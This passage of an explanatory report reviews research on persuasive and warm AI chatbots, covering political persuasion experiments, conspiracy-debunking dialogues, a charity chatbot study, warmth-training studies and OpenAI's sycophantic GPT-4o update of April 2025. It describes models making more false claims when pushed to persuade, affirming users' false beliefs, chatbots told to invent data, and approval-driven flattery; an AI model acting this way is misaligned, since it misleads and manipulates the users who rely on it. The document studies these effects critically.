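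The blueprint depends on the same attribution error that makes a trained speaker seem naturally charismatic. Schuller and colleagues write that developers can exploit this error to make a machine seem charismatic too. This is close to manipulation, defined as influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning, though a false impression of character does not by itself change anyone's decision. But several of the proposed uses, such as sales and negotiation, would rely on that impression to change people's decisions.

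The blueprint warns that charisma is not bound to any particular values, that people could misuse it for unethical purposes, and that many of the applications carry risks. It also mentions research linking psychopathic traits in people to the influence component of charisma, so the ability to lead others doesn't imply good intentions towards them. The blueprint has a section on ethics, but a warning against unethical goals doesn't help much with harder cases, such as a tutor that is meant to help but sounds so confident that students stop checking its answers.

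They also cite the weak results for virtual leadership, an average effect of 0.01 on performance, but conclude that identifying the vocal and verbal markers of charisma could be especially valuable now that so much communication is virtual. Better knowledge of the markers might produce better machines, but it might equally show that the markers have little effect on what people do when nobody is in the room with them.

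*Automatic Speech-Based Charisma Recognition and the Impact of Integrating Auxiliary Characteristics* (Amiriparian, Schuller and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that estimate from a recording how charismatic a speaker sounds. Other researchers have trained a program to find charismatic tactics in text, using examples that ChatGPT wrote. Developers could use scores from programs like these as the reward in the learning-based method, and train an assistant to score higher without asking any users. The gig workers' results suggest a flaw in that plan, because the version of a message that scored higher for charisma did not reliably get more work done.

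## Persuasion experiments with chatbots

The Danish researchers changed a machine's voice but kept its words the same. In most experiments on persuasion by chatbots, the words change too, so the experiments can test whether chatbots persuade people by their manner or by the evidence they give. None of the experiments below involved training a chatbot to be charismatic, but in several, researchers instructed one to tell stories, use metaphors, appeal to moral values or build rapport, which are charismatic tactics or close to them.

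These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how much people like or trust the chatbot, what they believe afterwards, and what they do. A charismatic manner improved people's opinions of human speakers more reliably than it changed their beliefs or actions, so people may also like a chatbot without being persuaded by it.

### Arguing about 707 political positions

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured changes in political beliefs. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most capable models when the experiments ended in May 2025. The conversations covered 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and housing. Participants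 rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

For each conversation, the researchers randomly picked one of eight instructions for the model. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and people in those conversations afterward agreed 8.3 points more than the control group. The table shows how much the other instructions raised or lowered this effect, averaged over all three experiments. The last column gives the number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third experiment, which tested only leading commercial models.

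| Instruction to the model | Change in persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Use any of the strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
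| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Facts and evidence worked best, raising the total effect to 10.6 points. Storytelling, one of the nine verbal charismatic tactics, made no detectable difference, and with so many participants, an effect of more than half a point in either direction is unlikely. Appeals to moral values did slightly worse than the basic instruction. These appeals resemble the moral conviction tactic, except that the models fitted the argument to whatever the listener seemed to value, while a charismatic speaker states their own values.

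Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the number of claims can't fully explain the results, because models that pointed out how many other people agreed made almost as many claims as those that argued as if in a debate, and this didn't make them more persuasive. Perhaps claims about what other people think are weaker evidence than claims about the issue.

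These results don't show that stories are unpersuasive. The models that told stories made about a third as many claims as those that gave facts, so the comparison doesn't show what a story would add to the same evidence. The storytelling instruction also encouraged models to share personal experiences, which they don't have. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such strategies may work less well for an AI than for a person, for example if people find an AI less empathetic.

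A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive. This fits the idea that AI persuades by producing relevant information faster than anyone can type it, but the result alone doesn't show why the AI was more persuasive.

### Training a model to change minds

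Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive through training. In one method, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method worked better. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the freely available Llama models. It made a small Llama model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too alike to leave much choice.

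This method resembles preference training, but it rewards replies for changing people's minds instead of pleasing them. It didn't restrict how replies persuaded, so the second model could have picked stories or stirring language if those had worked best. In the Llama models, where the method helped most, the second model picked replies with more factual claims, about one more per conversation.

Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers had an AI with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it had to give many facts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 14 points in one experiment and 10 in another. Picking the most persuasive replies also lowered the accuracy of the Llama models,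 though only by about 2 points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, which had barely affected persuasion, raised accuracy by almost 5 points.

Combining the most effective model, instruction and training raised the effect to 15.9 points. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. So a person talking to the most persuasive version would have read nearly seven inaccurate claims, against about one in the average conversation.

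The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of looking for ever more evidence for a position. They can still mislead people, though, and a month later GPT-4o's conversations still had about 40% of their original effect.

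These results give developers a reason not to reward an assistant for changing people's minds, whatever method it uses. Accuracy fell when models were instructed or trained to persuade, so the results don't show that metaphors or a lively tone make a model less accurate. Researchers have separately tested whether a friendlier manner reduces accuracy by training models to be warm.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

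Persuasive skill can also help correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe a theory and their reasons for believing it, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered. Many psychologists had expected believers to resist counterevidence because the theories met a psychological need.

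A patient, polite chatbot that answers everything a believer brings up might succeed because of its manner, its evidence or both. *Just the Facts* (2026), by the same three researchers, tested this by removing one element at a time. Across two experiments, the first using GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2, a total of 2,193 Americans rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot.

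| What participants got | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 1 | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 1 | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
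| One tailored message, with no conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 2 | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence clearly made the AI less persuasive. Without it, the AI relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking a believer in a 9/11 conspiracy to think of the victims. According to a second AI that rated the conversations, this version used far more stories and metaphors than the standard one, by 1.8 standard deviations, and built just as much rapport. These are charismatic tactics, and on their own they produced about a third of the usual reduction in belief. Even that may overstate their effect, since belief also fell slightly after chats about unrelated topics, such as cats and dogs.

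The AI that had to inform instead of persuade gave about as much evidence as the standard version but built much less rapport (1.4 standard deviations less), meaning that it did less to validate people and find common ground with them. Belief fell just as far. Rapport is close to warmth, one component of charisma, so this is a fairly direct test of what warmth adds when the evidence stays about the same. It seems to add little, though the estimate is imprecise. The data fit anything from about 4 points less persuasion without the rapport to 5 points more, and 4 points would be over a third of the whole effect. Costello and colleagues have shown that an AI doesn't need rapport to change minds, but they haven't shown that rapport never helps.

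Rand had already told Nieman Lab that a version of the chatbot without the rapport worked just as well, and guessed that a rude one would do worse. The 2026 experiments didn't test rudeness, so developers can't conclude from them that an unpleasant chatbot would be just as persuasive.

The result for short replies also qualifies the finding that replies with more claims are more persuasive. The short version used half as many words and made about 18 claims instead of 26. If each claim added 0.3 points, as in the political experiments, its effect should have been about two and a half points smaller, but the data make a difference of even two points unlikely. For someone who believes a specific theory for specific reasons, counterevidence that addresses those reasons may matter more than the amount of counterevidence.

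People don't seem to have changed their minds out of deference to an AI. Those who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more, but those who trusted it less also changed theirs. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a further experiment with 955 people, in which belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

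These findings make persuasion by chatbots look more respectable than the political experiments do. The difference may come mostly from what the models were asked to argue. An AI arguing that the moon landing was real has plenty of true evidence to choose from, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' models had to defend whichever position they were assigned, and for some positions they may have run out of good evidence before the conversation ended. The same skill can be used to promote true or false beliefs, and MIT Sloan, the business school where Rand worked on the 2024 study, reports that the researchers warned that someone could use the technology to spread conspiracy beliefs.

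### Gloomy chatbots and a wildlife charity

People can change a belief without giving anything up, so experiments need to test action separately. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and the UK chat for three minutes with a version of GPT-4o that asked them to donate to a fictional charity for animals that had lost their habitat to growing cities. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give, so this was a fairly mild test of generosity.

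The researchers wrote eight versions of the chatbot, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. None of these traits is charisma, though emotional appeals overlap with it and optimism is somewhat like expressing confidence.

Donations didn't differ clearly between the eight versions (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots tended to raise more than optimistic ones, but the difference was small and only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Earlier evidence is no firmer, because Genç and colleagues give conflicting accounts of a previous experiment by the same lead researcher. They report in one place that optimism increased donations and in another that it affected only trust.

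Opinions of the chatbot changed more clearly, and in the opposite direction. Participants rated the pessimistic versions 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence, and felt worse after talking to them.

This seems odd, because people who trusted the chatbot more gave more. Each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92. But those figures come from comparing individuals, while the effect of pessimism comes from comparing whole groups. Suppose that 60% of people trust an optimistic chatbot and give €6 each, while the rest give €3. The chatbot raises €4.80 a person. A pessimistic chatbot gets a euro more from both kinds of people, €7 and €4, but only 50% trust it. It raises €5.50 a person, even though fewer people trust it and those who do still give €3 more than those who don't.

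That example is invented, but something like it could explain the real results. If trust and competence cause donations, the pessimistic chatbots should have lost about 55 cents a person by seeming less trustworthy and competent, and something else about them must have raised donations by more than that. Or trust may have very little effect on donations, and generous people may think better of whoever is asking.

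Genç and colleagues suggest that participants gave money to relieve the bad mood the chatbot had put them in, and they worry that companies could exploit this. Their explanation is possible, but they didn't test it, and participants who felt better generally gave more.

The content could also explain the difference. The pessimistic chatbots had instructions never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death, while the optimistic ones talked about successes. Someone who hears that animals are dying may reasonably conclude that the need is greater. That conclusion would have been wrong here, because every chatbot also had instructions to make up its data and stories. So the experiment doesn't show that a gloomy tone raises more money when the content is the same.

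It does show that users' opinions of a chatbot are a poor guide to how much it influences them. A company that checked for undue pressure by asking users whether they trusted its chatbot might keep the more influential version. A chatbot can also change people's beliefs without being liked more. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked both to a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and to a control chatbot. They did not clearly like either one more or find it more convincing. The researchers take this to mean that participants were unaware of the influence, but a person could notice that a chatbot was arguing for something and still rate it about the same. With only 53 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in liking.

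### Sounding sure

In an experiment by Genç and colleagues, authoritative and submissive chatbots raised about the same amount of money. The authoritative chatbots made statements and avoided words like "perhaps", while the submissive ones apologised, hesitated and asked questions. Participants saw the submissive chatbots as slightly more benevolent, by 0.21 points, but trusted the two styles about equally overall. The experiment comes close to testing whether an assistant persuades more when it sounds certain than when it hedges, regardless of its evidence.

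The comparison was fairly weak because many people couldn't tell the styles apart. When the researchers asked another 193 people to identify the style, 59% got it right. Only about a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds like confidence. A more obvious difference in style might still affect donations.

Other evidence suggests that sounding sure matters, but it is mostly about people's opinions rather than their actions. Genç and colleagues cite two studies in which an assertive tone affected how confident a language model seemed and how many factual errors people thought it had made. The evidence on actions comes from voice rather than text. The drivers in Sønderborg stayed on the wrong route longer with the livelier navigation system. So a confident manner probably makes an assistant seem more reliable, and may make people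 slower to abandon its advice. It could plausibly make written arguments more convincing too, but there is little direct evidence for this.

### The same evidence in a different manner

Developers deciding how an assistant should talk need experiments that give people the same evidence in a plain version and a charismatic one. Such experiments with chatbots seem to be scarce. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to October 2025, lists five influences on how persuasive a model is: whether people can reply to it, how large and capable it is, whether people know it is an AI, what instructions it has, and how far it adapts to the individual. Manner isn't listed separately and would fall under the instructions, along with the choice of arguments.

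One experiment in the survey comes fairly close. El Baff and colleagues used language models to rewrite weak political arguments in a style meant for liberal or conservative readers, and the new versions were rated more effective. But a rewritten argument may contain better reasons as well as better phrasing, and readers may rate an argument as effective without changing their minds. Genç and colleagues also mention research in which rhetorical questions, another charismatic tactic, helped to predict how persuasive a text was. This correlation may arise because good writers use rhetorical questions and also have good arguments.

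The conspiracy experiment with less rapport is the most useful comparison, because the evidence stayed nearly the same and the researchers measured belief. However, the experiment removed warmth, which is part of affability. A charismatic assistant would present the same evidence with metaphors, moral conviction and high goals. Neither *Just the Facts* nor the political experiments compared this with the same evidence in plain language.

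## Five language models trained to be warm

The persuasion experiments mostly changed a chatbot's instructions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, instead retrained language models and then counted their mistakes. *Nature* published their study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, on 29 April 2026. The study is the closest thing to a controlled test of training an assistant for charisma, although it covers only warmth and not the power to lead.

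### Rewriting 3,667 replies

The researchers started with a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They sorted these into types, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals, and drew equally from each type so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm in only one kind of task. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies.

GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). GPT-4o had to keep every fact and technical detail and add very little length. It also had to show empathy, reassure and encourage the user, validate the user's feelings, write casually and say "we". The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies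 with the originals to check that GPT-4o had kept the content.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They measured warmth with GPT-2, an old and much smaller language model, which estimated how much more likely a reply was to follow words like "My friend said" than words like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training examples and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

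The measure is crude. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that it agreed with people only 31% of the time about which of two replies was more empathetic. But people who rated the replies for Ibrahim and colleagues also found the retrained models warmer, which is better evidence that the training worked.

### More mistakes, especially with sad users

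The researchers tested each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, before and after the warmth training. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with those two people gave to a sample of them. The marking was lenient, because a reply counted as correct if any part of it matched the right answer.

The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), gives an example in which a user says they think Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and asks whether he did. The original model answered that he did not, and that he and Eva Braun killed themselves in his Berlin bunker. The warm model offered to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and answered that many people believe Hitler escaped, and that declassified American documents support the idea.

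The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four subjects. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and subjects, was 7.4 points, or about 60% of the original models' error rate.

The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points. The earlier version of the study reports results for each model, which help explain the difference. The table shows error rates on plain questions and on questions from a user who says they are sad and states a false belief.

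| Model | Plain question, original | Plain question, warm | Sad and mistaken user, original | Sad and mistaken user, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 29.3% | 29.5% | 33.6% | 48.6% |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% | 32.1% | 25.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen-32b | 17.3% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 50.7% |
| Llama-70b | 21.5% | 26.3% | 28.1% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 12.2% | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 25.4% | 24.2% | 38.9% |

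Four of the five models got worse by 10 to 30 percentage points when the user was sad and mistaken. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small got worse by more than 10 points, and Llama-8b hardly changed. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, lost 4 points on plain questions and 7 when the user was sad and mistaken. The press release gives the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", but that describes a relative increase, and the average relative increase was 60%.

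Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs, but the absolute difference was small. When a user added a false belief to a plain question, the error rate rose by an average of 4.9 points in the original models and 6.7 points in the warm ones. The rise was 38% larger in the warm models, or fewer than two extra wrong answers per hundred questions. Most of the gap in error rates between the warm and original models was already there when the user stated nothing false.

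The difference was larger when users were sad. A false belief then raised the error rate by 5.0 points in the original models and 8.3 points in the warm ones. Even without a false belief, sadness widened the gap in error rates between the warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points in the published analysis. Anger and happiness had no clear effect on this gap, and it shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

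The sad messages were fairly artificial. A user might write that nothing seemed to be going right and then ask a trivia question. The researchers acknowledge that their tests could overstate the risk if people rarely combine emotions and factual questions in this way. Probably few people do so with trivia, but someone asking about a relative's symptoms may well be upset and wrong about the cause.

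### Ruling out a broken model

Retraining can damage a model's abilities or safeguards as well as change its tone, so the researchers ran several checks. On standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

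Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies were slightly less accurate. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most informative check was to train three of the models, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning concise, direct and free of emotion. The cold models' results were between 3 points worse and 13 points better than the originals'. This suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations was not enough on its own to cause the warm models' mistakes.

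But cold replies are not a neutral comparison, because learning to get to the point may make a model more accurate, which could hide any damage from the retraining itself. The cold Llama-70b scored 7 points higher than the original on the plain questions, so the cold style, or something else about the training, affected accuracy. A better comparison would retrain the model on the same replies with their tone unchanged.

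Besides changing the models' tone, the warm rewriting taught them to reassure users and validate their feelings. A model trained on thousands of such examples might start validating beliefs as well. GPT-4o may also have softened some corrections while rewriting, which a check of 50 replies could easily miss. Because the study tests friendliness and validation together, it can't show that friendly wording alone makes a model less accurate.

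Telling models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training them to be warm. Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose by 4 points, and it fell only when a user stated a false belief and was also angry, sad or facing high stakes. Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user stated a false belief.

### The same replies with their tone unchanged

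In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published the missing comparison. They took 15,870 conversations from the same collection and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm versions of them. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on three of the question sets the Oxford team had used.

| Questions | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
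|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original replies hurt the models' test performance as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to training the models on long, casual conversations and then testing them on short questions.

This seriously challenges the Oxford result but doesn't overturn it. All three models had about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes), and retraining seems to harm small models more. Llama-8b was also the only model in the Oxford study that lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations, which could have done more damage. In the larger Oxford models, cold training on the same kind of conversations did little or no harm, though a mismatch alone should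 have harmed those models too. Most likely, retraining explains most of the damage in small models, and warmth explains at least part of it in larger ones. Training a large model on the unchanged replies could test this.

The reply also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, the three models disagreed with the user's opinion in only about 4% to 6% of cases, so warmth could hardly have made them more agreeable.

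A second experiment in the same paper was less favourable to warmth. Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, which should remove most of the mismatch. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support.

The all-warm version kept scores for misconceptions, trivia and medicine within 3 points of the untrained models. But it made all three models less honest, by 9 to 23 points, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise holds to be true. Models trained with the varied tone scored 7 to 29 points higher on honesty than the all-warm ones. The firm replies in their training may also have taught them to correct users, so tone may not explain the whole difference. Shi and colleagues conclude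 that warmth is not the root cause of unreliability. That seems right for factual recall in their models, but uniform warmth came with a loss of honesty.

They also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions. Unlike in the Oxford study, emotion tended to make the models more honest and slightly less sycophantic. But medical reasoning usually got worse. Llama's score fell from 43% to 29% before any retraining, partly because it sometimes directed upset users to crisis services instead of answering them. So a sad message doesn't always make a model more likely to agree, and the effect depends a good deal on the model and the task.

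### Why warmth and agreement might go together

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that language models learn the connection from human writing. People who want to seem warm often soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting others. A model trained on their writing could learn warmth and evasion as one pattern, so fine-tuning it for warmth would also make it more evasive. Alternatively, people who rate replies in preference training may favour warmth over correctness. The Oxford study didn't test either explanation.

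Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, provide some evidence against the second. They measured sycophancy in three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. On all three tests, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

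On a test of whether models flatter people who ask for personal advice or spare their feelings, scores were between 41% and 53% after the first stage, when the models had only learned to predict text. Scores rose to between 75% and 84% after fine-tuning on example replies. The developers' choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered a lot, in addition to the human writing the models learned from first. Preference training may play a larger part in commercial assistants, whose developers rarely publish the intermediate versions.

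Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for the connection inside a model. A language model processes text as lists of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that separates, for example, warm replies from cold ones. They can then make the model warmer, without retraining it, by shifting the numbers along that direction.

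In Llama 2 7B, an older small model, the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlapped, but the two traits could be partly separated. Pushing against sycophancy cut the sycophancy score from 85 to 46 but also cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. When the researchers separated the two directions mathematically and pushed for less sycophancy and more warmth together, sycophancy fell to 51.5 and warmth only to 43. Pushing towards warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, though sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise.

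A tendency to agree can't explain all the extra mistakes, because warm models also got more plain trivia questions wrong, and those contain no belief to endorse or feelings to protect. Damage from retraining could account for some of these errors. The warm style may also make a model vaguer. For example, when asked about the Apollo moon landings, one warm model said that some people believe in them and others have doubts.

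### Getting both at once

The five Oxford models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the warmth training on a current frontier model. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that a warmer version of GPT-5 showed "no rise in sycophancy" in internal tests. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company hadn't explained how the model's new touches, such as telling users "Good question", differed from sycophancy.

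There is better evidence on how current models balance the two. In *FIGS* (September 2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another AI played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages. A third AI scored the conversations separately for giving in to the user and for coldness, which meant ignoring, distorting or overriding what the user had shared.

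With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. These rates overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed. Seven of the models were cold in fewer than 6% of the conversations that tested for coldness. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was cold in 26% of them and had the lowest rate of sycophancy.

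When the researchers instructed the models to put accuracy first, all eight became much less sycophantic but also colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy fell from 64% to 7%, while its coldness rose from 5% to 42%. GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy fell from 27% to 3%, while its coldness rose from 1% to 15%. This is the same trade-off as in the Oxford study, except that here the researchers asked for accuracy and the models lost warmth.

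A third set of instructions told the models to hold their position under pressure while acknowledging what the user was going through. The researchers tried it on four models. Sycophancy fell by about half or more in each, to 25% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-6-Astra, and none became colder than with ordinary instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the instructions to their own scoring rules, so these instructions may work less well elsewhere. But the result shows that current models can often be kind to people while disagreeing with them, at least when instructed to.

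Building that into a model through training is harder to judge. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained small models on warm, calming replies to difficult users. The models stayed warm and resisted harmful requests better than models with generic warmth training. The varied tone that Shi and colleagues used improved honesty but didn't reliably make replies more empathetic. In a preliminary experiment, they rewarded one small model mainly for empathy, and it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

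Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. Shi and colleagues also recommend a combined reward, but neither team has tried one. A fair trial would need upset users who are wrong, since warm models did worst with them, as well as some who are right, so that the model doesn't learn to contradict everyone who sounds sad.

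## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update four days later. Unlike the Oxford researchers, who made their models warm on purpose, OpenAI caused the sycophancy by accident, partly by rewarding replies that users liked. It wasn't trying to make the model charismatic, so the case concerns sycophancy and users' approval, which only partly overlap with charisma.

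### How approval entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually updates ChatGPT. After fine-tuning the model, OpenAI trains it to give replies that score highly on a combination of reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

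An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank reply to a bad business plan scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If approval counts for four tenths, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, although nobody asked for flattery. A user may press thumbs-up because an answer solved the problem or because it was pleasant to read, and training reinforces the answer in both cases.

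OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, gave a simpler explanation. It said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, likewise report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's teams blamed the problem on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. None of these accounts describes a test that removed one change at a time, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

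OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences before April. ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal science and reasoning tests. But users liked the model, and engineers kept using the method although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

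### Good results and a bad feeling

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

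The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured users' approval, which the training had just rewarded. A good result mostly confirmed that the training had increased approval.

Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before launch, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

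OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test metrics. It released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI had finished releasing the update by Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT gets before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

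People in the A/B test liked a model that the public then mocked, which is a little odd. The complaints may have come from an unusually critical minority. Or people may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many replies, which a thumbs-up on a single reply wouldn't capture. This second explanation would fit OpenAI's admission that it hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

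The earlier version, from March, had the same problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The April update lasted only a few days, so it can't explain most of a problem that continued through the spring and summer. We also can't tell from case reports how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

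OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It continued to train on users' preferences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a program that decides which model should answer each request and learns partly from how often users prefer a reply and partly from measured correctness.

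### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

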